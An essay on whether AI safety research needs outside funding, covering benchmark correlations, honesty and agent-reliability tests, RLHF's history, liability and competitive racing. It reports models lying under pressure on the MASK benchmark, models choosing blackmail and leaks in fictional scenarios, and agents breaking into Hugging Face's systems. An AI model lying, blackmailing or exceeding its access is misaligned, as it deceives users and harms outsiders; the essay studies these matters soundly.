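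The sample is also limited to 26 chat models, none newer than 2024. A rough calculation that treats the models as unrelated gives a 95% range of about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA, and about −63% to +8% for human-written jailbreaks. The TruthfulQA result is solid, but the jailbreak result is consistent with no relationship. The true ranges are wider because many of the models are closely related. The models also differ enormously in size, and the link could be weaker among the few leading models that most companies choose between.

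Finally, a low correlation between a benchmark and general capability doesn't mean that companies will neglect the problem it measures. OpenAI, for example, got its small models to guess far less without making them more accurate. The correlation is evidence about what happens as models scale up, but the objection to outside funding concerns everything companies do, including fixing problems deliberately.

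### Larger and newer samples

Desai, Truong and colleagues repeated much of the exercise in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped from the main analysis. Ethics tests again ranked models much as capability tests did. Tests of bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour ranked them in either a similar order or roughly the reverse. For bias tests, this is a less favourable result than Ren and colleagues reported. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024, so the original pattern was not limited to early chat models.

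BBQ is often the only bias test reported in recent commercial model releases. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

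Desai and colleagues also found a reason to distrust low correlations. Benchmarks with the same answer format tended to rank models alike, and format predicted agreement better than subject did. Tests graded by a language model formed a separate group. Capability tests mostly have an answer key, while a person or a program has to judge whether a jailbreak has produced a harmful answer. The grading may therefore explain some of the apparent independence of jailbreak resistance from general capability. Desai and colleagues caution that they did not adjust for the general factor behind all the scores.

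Whether a benchmark's scores rise with general capability can depend on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and judge whether each record is unsafe. Its main metric, F1, measures how well a model identifies unsafe records and doesn't directly count the safe ones it correctly clears. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores across 20 models, but the share of safe records correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have had an F1 of 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models that completed the test.

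Wang and colleagues, all independent researchers, call their analysis exploratory. Their most useful result may be that an apparent trade-off between clearing safe records and refusing harmful tasks disappeared when they included more models. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore not a good reason for a funder to move money.

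The same caution applies to signs that some dangers grow with capability. In a sample of 21 models, those with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, mentions preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more without being attacked. It adds that few benchmarks give severe failures more weight than mild ones.

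### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren and colleagues recommended designing new tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability, and several of them then helped build one for honesty. A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. TruthfulQA cannot separate the two, because a model that fails a question may be lying or may not know the answer.

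*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. Testers first find out what the model believes, then pressure it to say something else and check whether it contradicts itself (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, including invented statistics and falsehoods that the model has to keep defending. For example, a model might say in a neutral conversation that a drug has serious side effects, then say it has none when asked to write as the manufacturer's press officer. More knowledge would not prevent the false statement, because the model already knows the truth.

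On MASK, an honesty benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Leading models often lied under pressure, even though most did well on truthfulness tests. Simple interventions inside the model improved honesty. This fits the case for redirecting research effort to such problems, since scale did not solve this one and researchers could reduce it. But customers may have little reason to pay for a fix. A drug company that uses a model as a press officer could even prefer a persuasive, dishonest answer, although it might harm patients who take the drug.

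### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a company database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. They ran 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark five times each.

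| Dimension | What the researchers checked | Change in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether identical runs have the same result, with similar steps and costs | Little |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already near the top for failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches success, and separates successes from failures | Better match, mixed results on separation |
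| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how severely | Far fewer violations |

Overall reliability improved only slightly in that time, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. For a single task with success rate *p*, consistency of results is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three scores 0.2², or 0.04.

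Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The formula may also contribute. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 60% and then to 100% as it learns, its consistency goes from 1 to 0.04 and back to 1. Some inconsistency may therefore be a stage that agents pass through as they become more capable, although two years of progress was not enough to remove it.

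Ren and colleagues' criticism of calibration research also applies to the predictability score. This score is based on the Brier score, so it rises when an agent becomes more accurate, even if its calibration stays the same. Because predictability makes up a third of the overall reliability score, the small overall gain may overstate how much reliability improved apart from accuracy.

Calibration measured on its own also improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Ren and colleagues had found little connection between calibration and accuracy, so by their advice it would be a good subject for safety research. But companies improved it anyway, and Rabanser and colleagues think the gains in calibration and safety suggest deliberate work during training. Agents still did not consistently get better at telling their successes from their failures. A buyer who wants an agent to issue refunds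 unsupervised needs it to have that ability, so that it knows which cases to send to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers relied on a language model to judge them, and 26 airline tasks are too few to estimate how often the worst ones occur. OpenAI and Google wanted the measurements enough to contribute computing credits, but the project still relied partly on grants from the philanthropic funders Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving.

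### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

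On the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the horizon by about four fifths or more. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that we can learn nothing about reliable performance from a 50% standard, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%.

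Extending METR's curve gives a rough estimate of the horizon at those levels. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length and passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, the horizon is about half an hour at 95% and about four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish the 95% or 99% figure, and small errors in the curve would change both estimates a lot. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The uncertainty was already large for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put that model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

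A longer 50% horizon doesn't always come with a longer 80% horizon. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models had, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Less than five months later, METR published an 80% horizon for Mythos Preview that was almost seven times as long, though METR had changed its tasks and corrected an error by then. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and it expects the same at higher levels. If so, more capable models will also handle tasks of any given length more reliably, which is good evidence for the objection to outside funding.

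The horizons are compatible with the poor consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer can rely on the agent only for the tasks it always completes, and the average success rate doesn't show which tasks those are.

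Well-defined software tasks may also make AI look more reliable at ordinary work than it is. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks, on which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's researchers concede very few of their tasks are "punishing". An agent that deletes a customer's database and one that leaves a program unfinished can each count as one failure.

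METR gives practical reasons for stopping at 80%. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ruling out rarer failures would take far more testing. A tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000. METR's usual evaluation has about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks.

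## Learning from human feedback: safety research that made better products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. These researchers added little if companies would have had the method just as soon without them. If their work brought the method forward by years, it may also have sped up the commercial race that worried them.

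### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano and his co-authors published their version of the method in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that researchers first used the method to train Atari-playing programs and simple simulated robots.

Safety motivated the research on learning from human feedback. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, wrote that in the simplest plausible plan for aligning AI, people rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and train the system toward the actions they rate highly. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start on its harder problems, such as handling actions whose consequences nobody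 can easily evaluate.

Christiano hoped to train a language model this way by mid-2018. A team started by his colleague Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first project using the method in 2019, and other colleagues then worked on applying it to products. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

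### Comparisons, a reward model, and training

After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If it is asked a question, it may reply with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of requests, and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to imitate those answers. They then applied RLHF in three steps.

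1. **Collect comparisons.** The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. Ranking answers is usually quicker than writing them.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*. The scores predict which of two answers a person will prefer:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

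3. **Train against the reward model.** The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score includes a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation stage. Without it, the language model can find odd answers that score well but that people dislike.

The reward model lets a limited number of human judgments guide a much larger amount of training. But it learns what the contractors prefer, which can differ from what is true or safe. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to broader human values.

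### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Contractors who had not helped produce the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had.

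The smaller model was better than the larger one at doing what customers asked, though it did not know more. The test requests came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, and both resulting models did much worse on those requests than InstructGPT. A seller could therefore please customers more with a model less than a hundredth of the size, which costs far less to run, and companies were unlikely to ignore that for long.

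Some measures of safety improved as well. On tasks where the model should use only the text it was given, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the models still made up facts and could produce sexual and violent content without an explicit request.

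### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

In his 2023 defence, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding the method back would have let unused potential build up, making progress slower at first and then more sudden. He guessed, "wildly" in his own word, that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 would make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

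Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which was posted there. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was free, easy to use and built on a better underlying model, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

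Christiano cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had gone through reinforcement learning, and comparisons he had seen suggested that the improvement was real but modest. Habryka cited Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, training by imitation alone did not give a company a product it could sell.

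Both comparisons have problems. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so that model had also learned from human feedback, and the two models may have differed in other ways. The Sydney comparison relies on a guess about how Sydney was trained, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly. The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled the training. Their contractors preferred outputs from the full method to outputs from imitation alone about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, but the experiment didn't measure how many customers would have avoided a chatbot trained by imitation.

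Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the total than it first seemed. Habryka put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so on his figures RLHF alone accounts for at least four to eight weeks. Nobody has measured any of this, and the estimates leave out Habryka's bigger worry, that a race between very large companies would make AI harder to regulate.

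### How much sooner the method came

Habryka's main evidence that RLHF was not inevitable was the delay before anyone else used it. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. He said that in that time no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He overlooked DeepMind, which presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and helped build Sparrow, so Sparrow doesn't show that a company without safety researchers would have developed RLHF.

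Christiano was sure that somebody would have used RLHF sooner or later. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good". Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so he was a poor example of what purely commercial researchers would do.

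Simpler alternatives followed quickly once RLHF had proved effective. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three from 2023 and 2024. One of them, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Another needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. These methods show how much effort researchers put into the problem once it mattered commercially, but their inventors had the RLHF papers to build on. The evidence fits safety research having had a lead of perhaps a year or two, and ten years is implausible given how much customers liked the result.

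Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Any harm then has to be weighed against the benefit.

His answer is right, but it also limits what he can claim. In the formula for counterfactual impact, the benefit depends on how many years sooner a result comes, and for RLHF so does most of the harm. A defender can't claim both that the work gave safety researchers two extra years with the method and that companies would have had it at the same time anyway. The benefit also depends on how well researchers used the extra time. Christiano thought the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that most of the follow-up research did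 not work well on models as small as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have studied something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF. He had expected some of those follow-ups to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

### The safety-capabilities balance

If safety research can speed up AI, funders need a way to tell which projects do. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that researchers show their methods improve the balance between safety and general capability. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety score and general capability, such as accuracy on standard tests. The method should make a system safer than it would have become by default as models improved. More cautious researchers should aim for no gain in general capability.

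In an invented example, a chatbot scores 60 for safety, measured by how well it avoids false medical claims, and 50 for general capability. Among existing chatbots, each extra point of capability comes with one extra point of safety. One research group trains the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and another trains it on thousands of textbooks. Each method raises the safety score to 70.

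| Chatbot | Safety | General capability | Safety expected at that capability | Gain over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Trained to admit ignorance | 70 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Trained on textbooks | 70 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

Only training the chatbot to admit ignorance meets the criterion. The textbooks made the chatbot safer, but no safer than the next ordinary model with the same capability would have been.

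Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", which shouldn't be taken as a formula. Dividing safety by capability gives 1.2 for the original chatbot, 1.4 after the training in admitting ignorance and 1.17 after the textbooks. Adding 100 to every capability score changes nothing about the chatbots, but the ratios become 0.40, 0.47 and 0.44, so the textbooks now raise the ratio instead of lowering it. The gain over the trend is the same on either scale.

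They are suspicious of RLHF because users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences across many tasks can amount to making a model more intelligent. Scores on MT-Bench, the preference test, do correlate strongly with general capability. But whether InstructGPT meets the criterion depends on the measure. Its scores fell on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, while its truthfulness improved, so on those tests it meets even the stricter version. Customers still found it far more useful. A method can therefore make AI much easier to sell without improving general capability, and the money this brings in can speed up AI development.

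### Objections to the criterion

One objection is that some safety work needs more capable systems. A model has to understand the world fairly well before it can foresee that an action will hurt someone, and some long-term problems may not appear until models can reason better. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers need not build those capabilities themselves, because many other people already are, and there are plenty of neglected safety problems to study in the meantime. They also suggest dividing up goals that mix safety and capabilities. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, so a safety researcher can work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

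That reply is convincing for a single researcher choosing a project, but less so for a product. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice because it misunderstands drug interactions, the fix is to teach it about drug interactions, and patients won't care that this counts as a capability improvement.

The criterion can also be too strict. Suppose one method improves safety by 1 point and capability by 0, while another improves safety by 20 and capability by 1. Under a rule against any capability gain, a funder would choose the first. A funder who subtracted the harm from the benefit, as in the formula for counterfactual impact, would choose the second unless a point of capability did more harm than 19 points of safety did good. But Hendrycks has a reason for the stricter rule. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts he contributed to, is about how safety research could grow to include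 many more people. In a large field, small side effects add up, and researchers who are allowed to trade safety against capability have an incentive to judge their own trade generously.

Side effects are also hard to predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on standard tests, but this only shows what the method does today. In 2017 that would have meant measuring how well RLHF trained simulated robots and Atari players, and nobody could have predicted ChatGPT from those results. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that even Christiano had thought such a large commercial effect unlikely, because more capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF if it were that valuable. Measurement is still better than guessing from a project's title, but it works best for methods that are nearly ready to use.

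### The adoption dilemma

A safety method protects people only once a developer uses it. Companies readily adopt methods that improve their products, but they would often have paid for that research themselves. Research they would never pay for is more likely to need a grant, but it is also more likely to go unused.

Some research may go unused, such as work on power-averseness, which means training AI systems not to gain more power than a task requires. Hendrycks rates its importance highly and knew of only a handful of people working on it. He also lists the objection that it could make models less valuable, especially in war, and asks what military would want it.

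The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because using a finished method usually costs much less than inventing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the research for a method costs $10 million and building it into a product costs $2 million. A company will pay for both only if it expects to gain more than $12 million. If a grant pays for the research, the company will pay for the rest if it expects to gain more than $2 million.

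| Gain to the company | Without a grant | With a grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No research | Research goes unused |
| $5 million | No research | Company uses the method |
| $15 million | Company does the research and uses it | Company uses the method and saves $10 million |

The grant makes a difference only in the middle row, but that difference can be large. If ten companies each gain $5 million from a published method, they gain $50 million in total, even though none of them would have paid for the research alone.

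By 2022 RLHF clearly belonged in the bottom row. In 2017 researchers had used it to train some robots and Atari-playing agents, and few companies would have expected to make millions from it. Outside funding for it could have made a difference in 2017 but almost none in 2022. A funder has to judge what companies expect to gain at the time of the grant, and eventual profits are a poor guide to that.

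Methods in the top row can still become useful. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards once researchers have safety solutions ready. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are "lying around". Both arguments are reasonable, but they hold only if a law or crisis arrives while the method still suits current systems. A method built for the models of 2022 might be hard to apply to those of 2026.

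### Whether safety training makes products worse

A company's cost of adopting a safety method includes any loss of performance. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3. If *J* is a model's reasoning performance, then

**safety tax = J before safety training − J after safety training**

when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise.

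Training on human feedback lowered InstructGPT's scores on academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this drop by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the last step, and the contractors liked the resulting model just as much. For this model, the loss was small and customers gained a great deal overall.

Recent evidence is less favourable for training that teaches models to handle harmful requests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey reports that several methods reduce this damage, but a slight loss remains.

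The loss may come largely from how researchers build the training data. Another model or a person usually writes the reasoning in safety examples, in a style unlike that of the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to match the model's own way of reasoning. Compared with ordinary training on the same kind of data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one safety dataset and 21.2% for another, while the models stayed about as safe. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning suffered. If that holds for commercial models, much of the loss is avoidable. Companies also combine safety training with training for many other skills, so their finished products may lose less than experimental models that get safety examples at the end.

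Reducing the tax leads companies to adopt more safety methods even if they care no more about safety than before. A company will reject a safety method that brings in $5 million but costs $8 million in lost performance, and will use it if further research reduces the loss to $2 million. But a company that has already decided to train its model for safety has its own reason to pay for that research, because customers notice when a model gets worse at reasoning. A grant is more likely to make a difference when the tax is still high enough to keep companies from using the method.

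## Damage larger than the company: liability, bankruptcy and insurance

A company deciding whether to adopt a safety method counts the losses it would suffer without the method. For everyday errors, those losses are close to the full damage, because annoyed customers leave. In a disaster, the company might bear only a small part of the damage, because the victims may never have bought its product and bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose. Competition also makes delay expensive, and buyers can't tell which product has the lower rate of rare failures.

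### Harm to people who never bought the product

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. For example, an AI coding agent hurts a customer if it introduces a bug and shuts down the customer's systems, while a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes hurts outsiders. The AI company Hugging Face was such an outsider when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

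Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe product or pay more for a safer one. In the economic models that Trout reviews, this pressure can achieve much of what liability law does, though less when buyers know little about a product's safety. The commercial pressure to reduce hallucinations is an example. People who aren't customers can't apply this pressure, so they depend on the law to make the company pay for harming them.

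Trout concludes that existing incentives are least adequate for preventing rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so his employer would benefit if lawmakers agreed with him.

### How bankruptcy limits the incentive

A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that someone with $30,000 who might have to pay $100,000 in damages will treat the risk as a $30,000 one. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on the plant's safety, and it may build a plant that it should not have built at all.

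In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident does damage *L*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

**x + p(x) × L**

A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and which cares only about its average result, minimizes

**x + p(x) × y**

A firm with very few assets takes no care at all. Above that point, care rises with assets.

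Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $5 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but the damage is not absurdly large. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

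A safety measure costing $2 billion a year would remove the risk, giving society a net gain of $3 billion a year. If the developer is worth $800 billion, it expects to lose at most 0.1% of that, or $0.8 billion a year, without the measure. Rejecting the measure therefore saves it at least $1.2 billion a year, even if courts would hold it liable for all the damage.

The result depends on the cost recurring every year. If the company could pay $2 billion once for a fix that lasted ten years, it would avoid about $8 billion in expected losses, so it would have good reason to buy it. The possibility of bankruptcy therefore discourages continuing precautions, such as constant monitoring or slower releases, more than it discourages a lasting technical fix.

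The liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a cheaper measure costs $0.7 billion a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the measure saves the developer only $0.4 billion a year in expected losses, so the developer turns it down. Under negligence, the measure frees the developer from liability if courts accept it as adequate care, so the developer pays $0.7 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.8 billion. Shavell shows that, for this reason, limited assets generally weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability.

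But negligence law works only if courts know what adequate care is. The legal scholar Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law would require developers only to follow well-established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and he thinks strict liability would give developers a reason to find out.

### What large companies have to lose

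Trout reports that studies of environmental harm strongly support Shavell's argument, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But many leading AI developers are far richer than a typical drilling company.

Trout asked whether a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, would bankrupt an AI developer. He found this extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, since he estimated that each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A liability of that size could easily bankrupt smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025, because much of its value lay in staff and ideas that creditors could not easily sell. Trout had previously considered bankruptcy the industry's main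 incentive problem, and was surprised to find that other problems mattered more.

A company's market value is a reasonable measure of what its owners fear losing, since it includes expected future profits, but it can overstate what victims could collect, because those profits may vanish after a disaster. The owners of an $800 billion developer therefore have more than enough at stake to want to prevent a $20 billion accident. If bad publicity cut the company's value by a tenth, they would lose $80 billion, four times the damage. Bankruptcy weakens the incentive to prevent accidents only for disasters that would cause more damage than the whole company is worth.

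One company's accident can also damage its competitors. Trout compares the danger to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear plant accident that fed a public backlash against the whole industry. Every AI developer would benefit if the others prevented an accident like that, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the safety work.

### Competitive racing

Friedman describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two developers are about to release new models. Three more months of testing would save a developer $1 billion in expected accident losses, but if only one of them tests, it loses $3 billion of business to the other.

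| One developer's result | Other developer tests | Other developer skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Gains $1 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| Skips testing | Gains $3 billion | No change |

Each developer is $2 billion better off skipping the tests than running them, whatever the other does. So both skip them, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had tested.

A law requiring the tests would solve this problem, and an enforceable agreement between the developers could too. Research might also solve it by shortening the tests. If a better method cut them to two weeks, and a developer that tested when the other didn't then lost only $0.5 billion in business, each developer would gain by testing, regardless of what the other did.

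It is harder to show how much racing reduces safety spending in practice. According to Trout, OpenAI spent roughly 150% of its 2024 revenue on research and development. A start-up losing that much money has more immediate reason to fear falling behind than to fear a lawsuit over a rare disaster. Trout also cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

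The survey asked for opinions, and experts in many fields would probably say that safety deserves more attention. Neither the survey nor the press reports measure how much more the companies would spend on safety without rivals. Competition also encourages some safety work when customers can tell that one product is better, as it did with hallucinations.

### Failures too rare for buyers to see

Suppose one AI system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses and another once in a million. A buyer who uses either system 10,000 times will probably see no disaster, since the chance of that is about 90% with the first and 99% with the second. The maker of the safer system therefore struggles to charge more for it, and has less reason to pay for the improvement.

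Better testing can help, but it needs very large numbers. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough successes that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of producing them:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p**

By the rule of three in statistics, showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If a failure occurs, the tester needs more trials.

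*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research organization, did a similar calculation for driverless cars. The American death rate it used was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

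That estimate assumes a perfect record. If the cars killed people about as often as human drivers do, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure the rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was acceptable. Test driving can reveal the more common harms before a car goes on sale, but it cannot show whether the car kills fewer people than human drivers do.

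Chatbots are much cheaper to test than cars. If each trial cost one cent, three million would cost $30,000. Making the trials resemble real use and recognizing severe failures is harder. The rule of three does not cover attacks that the testers never thought of, and a new version of the model needs new tests. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other ways of demonstrating safety. Research into such methods would help both buyers and developers, because buyers could verify improvements they now have to take on trust, and developers could charge for them.

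### Robustness that costs more than it saves

Some companies have good reasons to spend little on robustness. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies do not need models built to resist attackers. Such models can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing power to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

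Raff and colleagues compare the losses from errors and attacks under each kind of model. Suppose an ordinary model is right 95% of the time, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it. If a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, a company should accept at most this loss of accuracy in exchange for robustness:

**0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points**

The robust model therefore has to be right at least 94.05% of the time, even without counting the extra cost of training. Companies often have a cheaper defence outside the model, such as putting cryptographic signatures on their training data to detect tampering.

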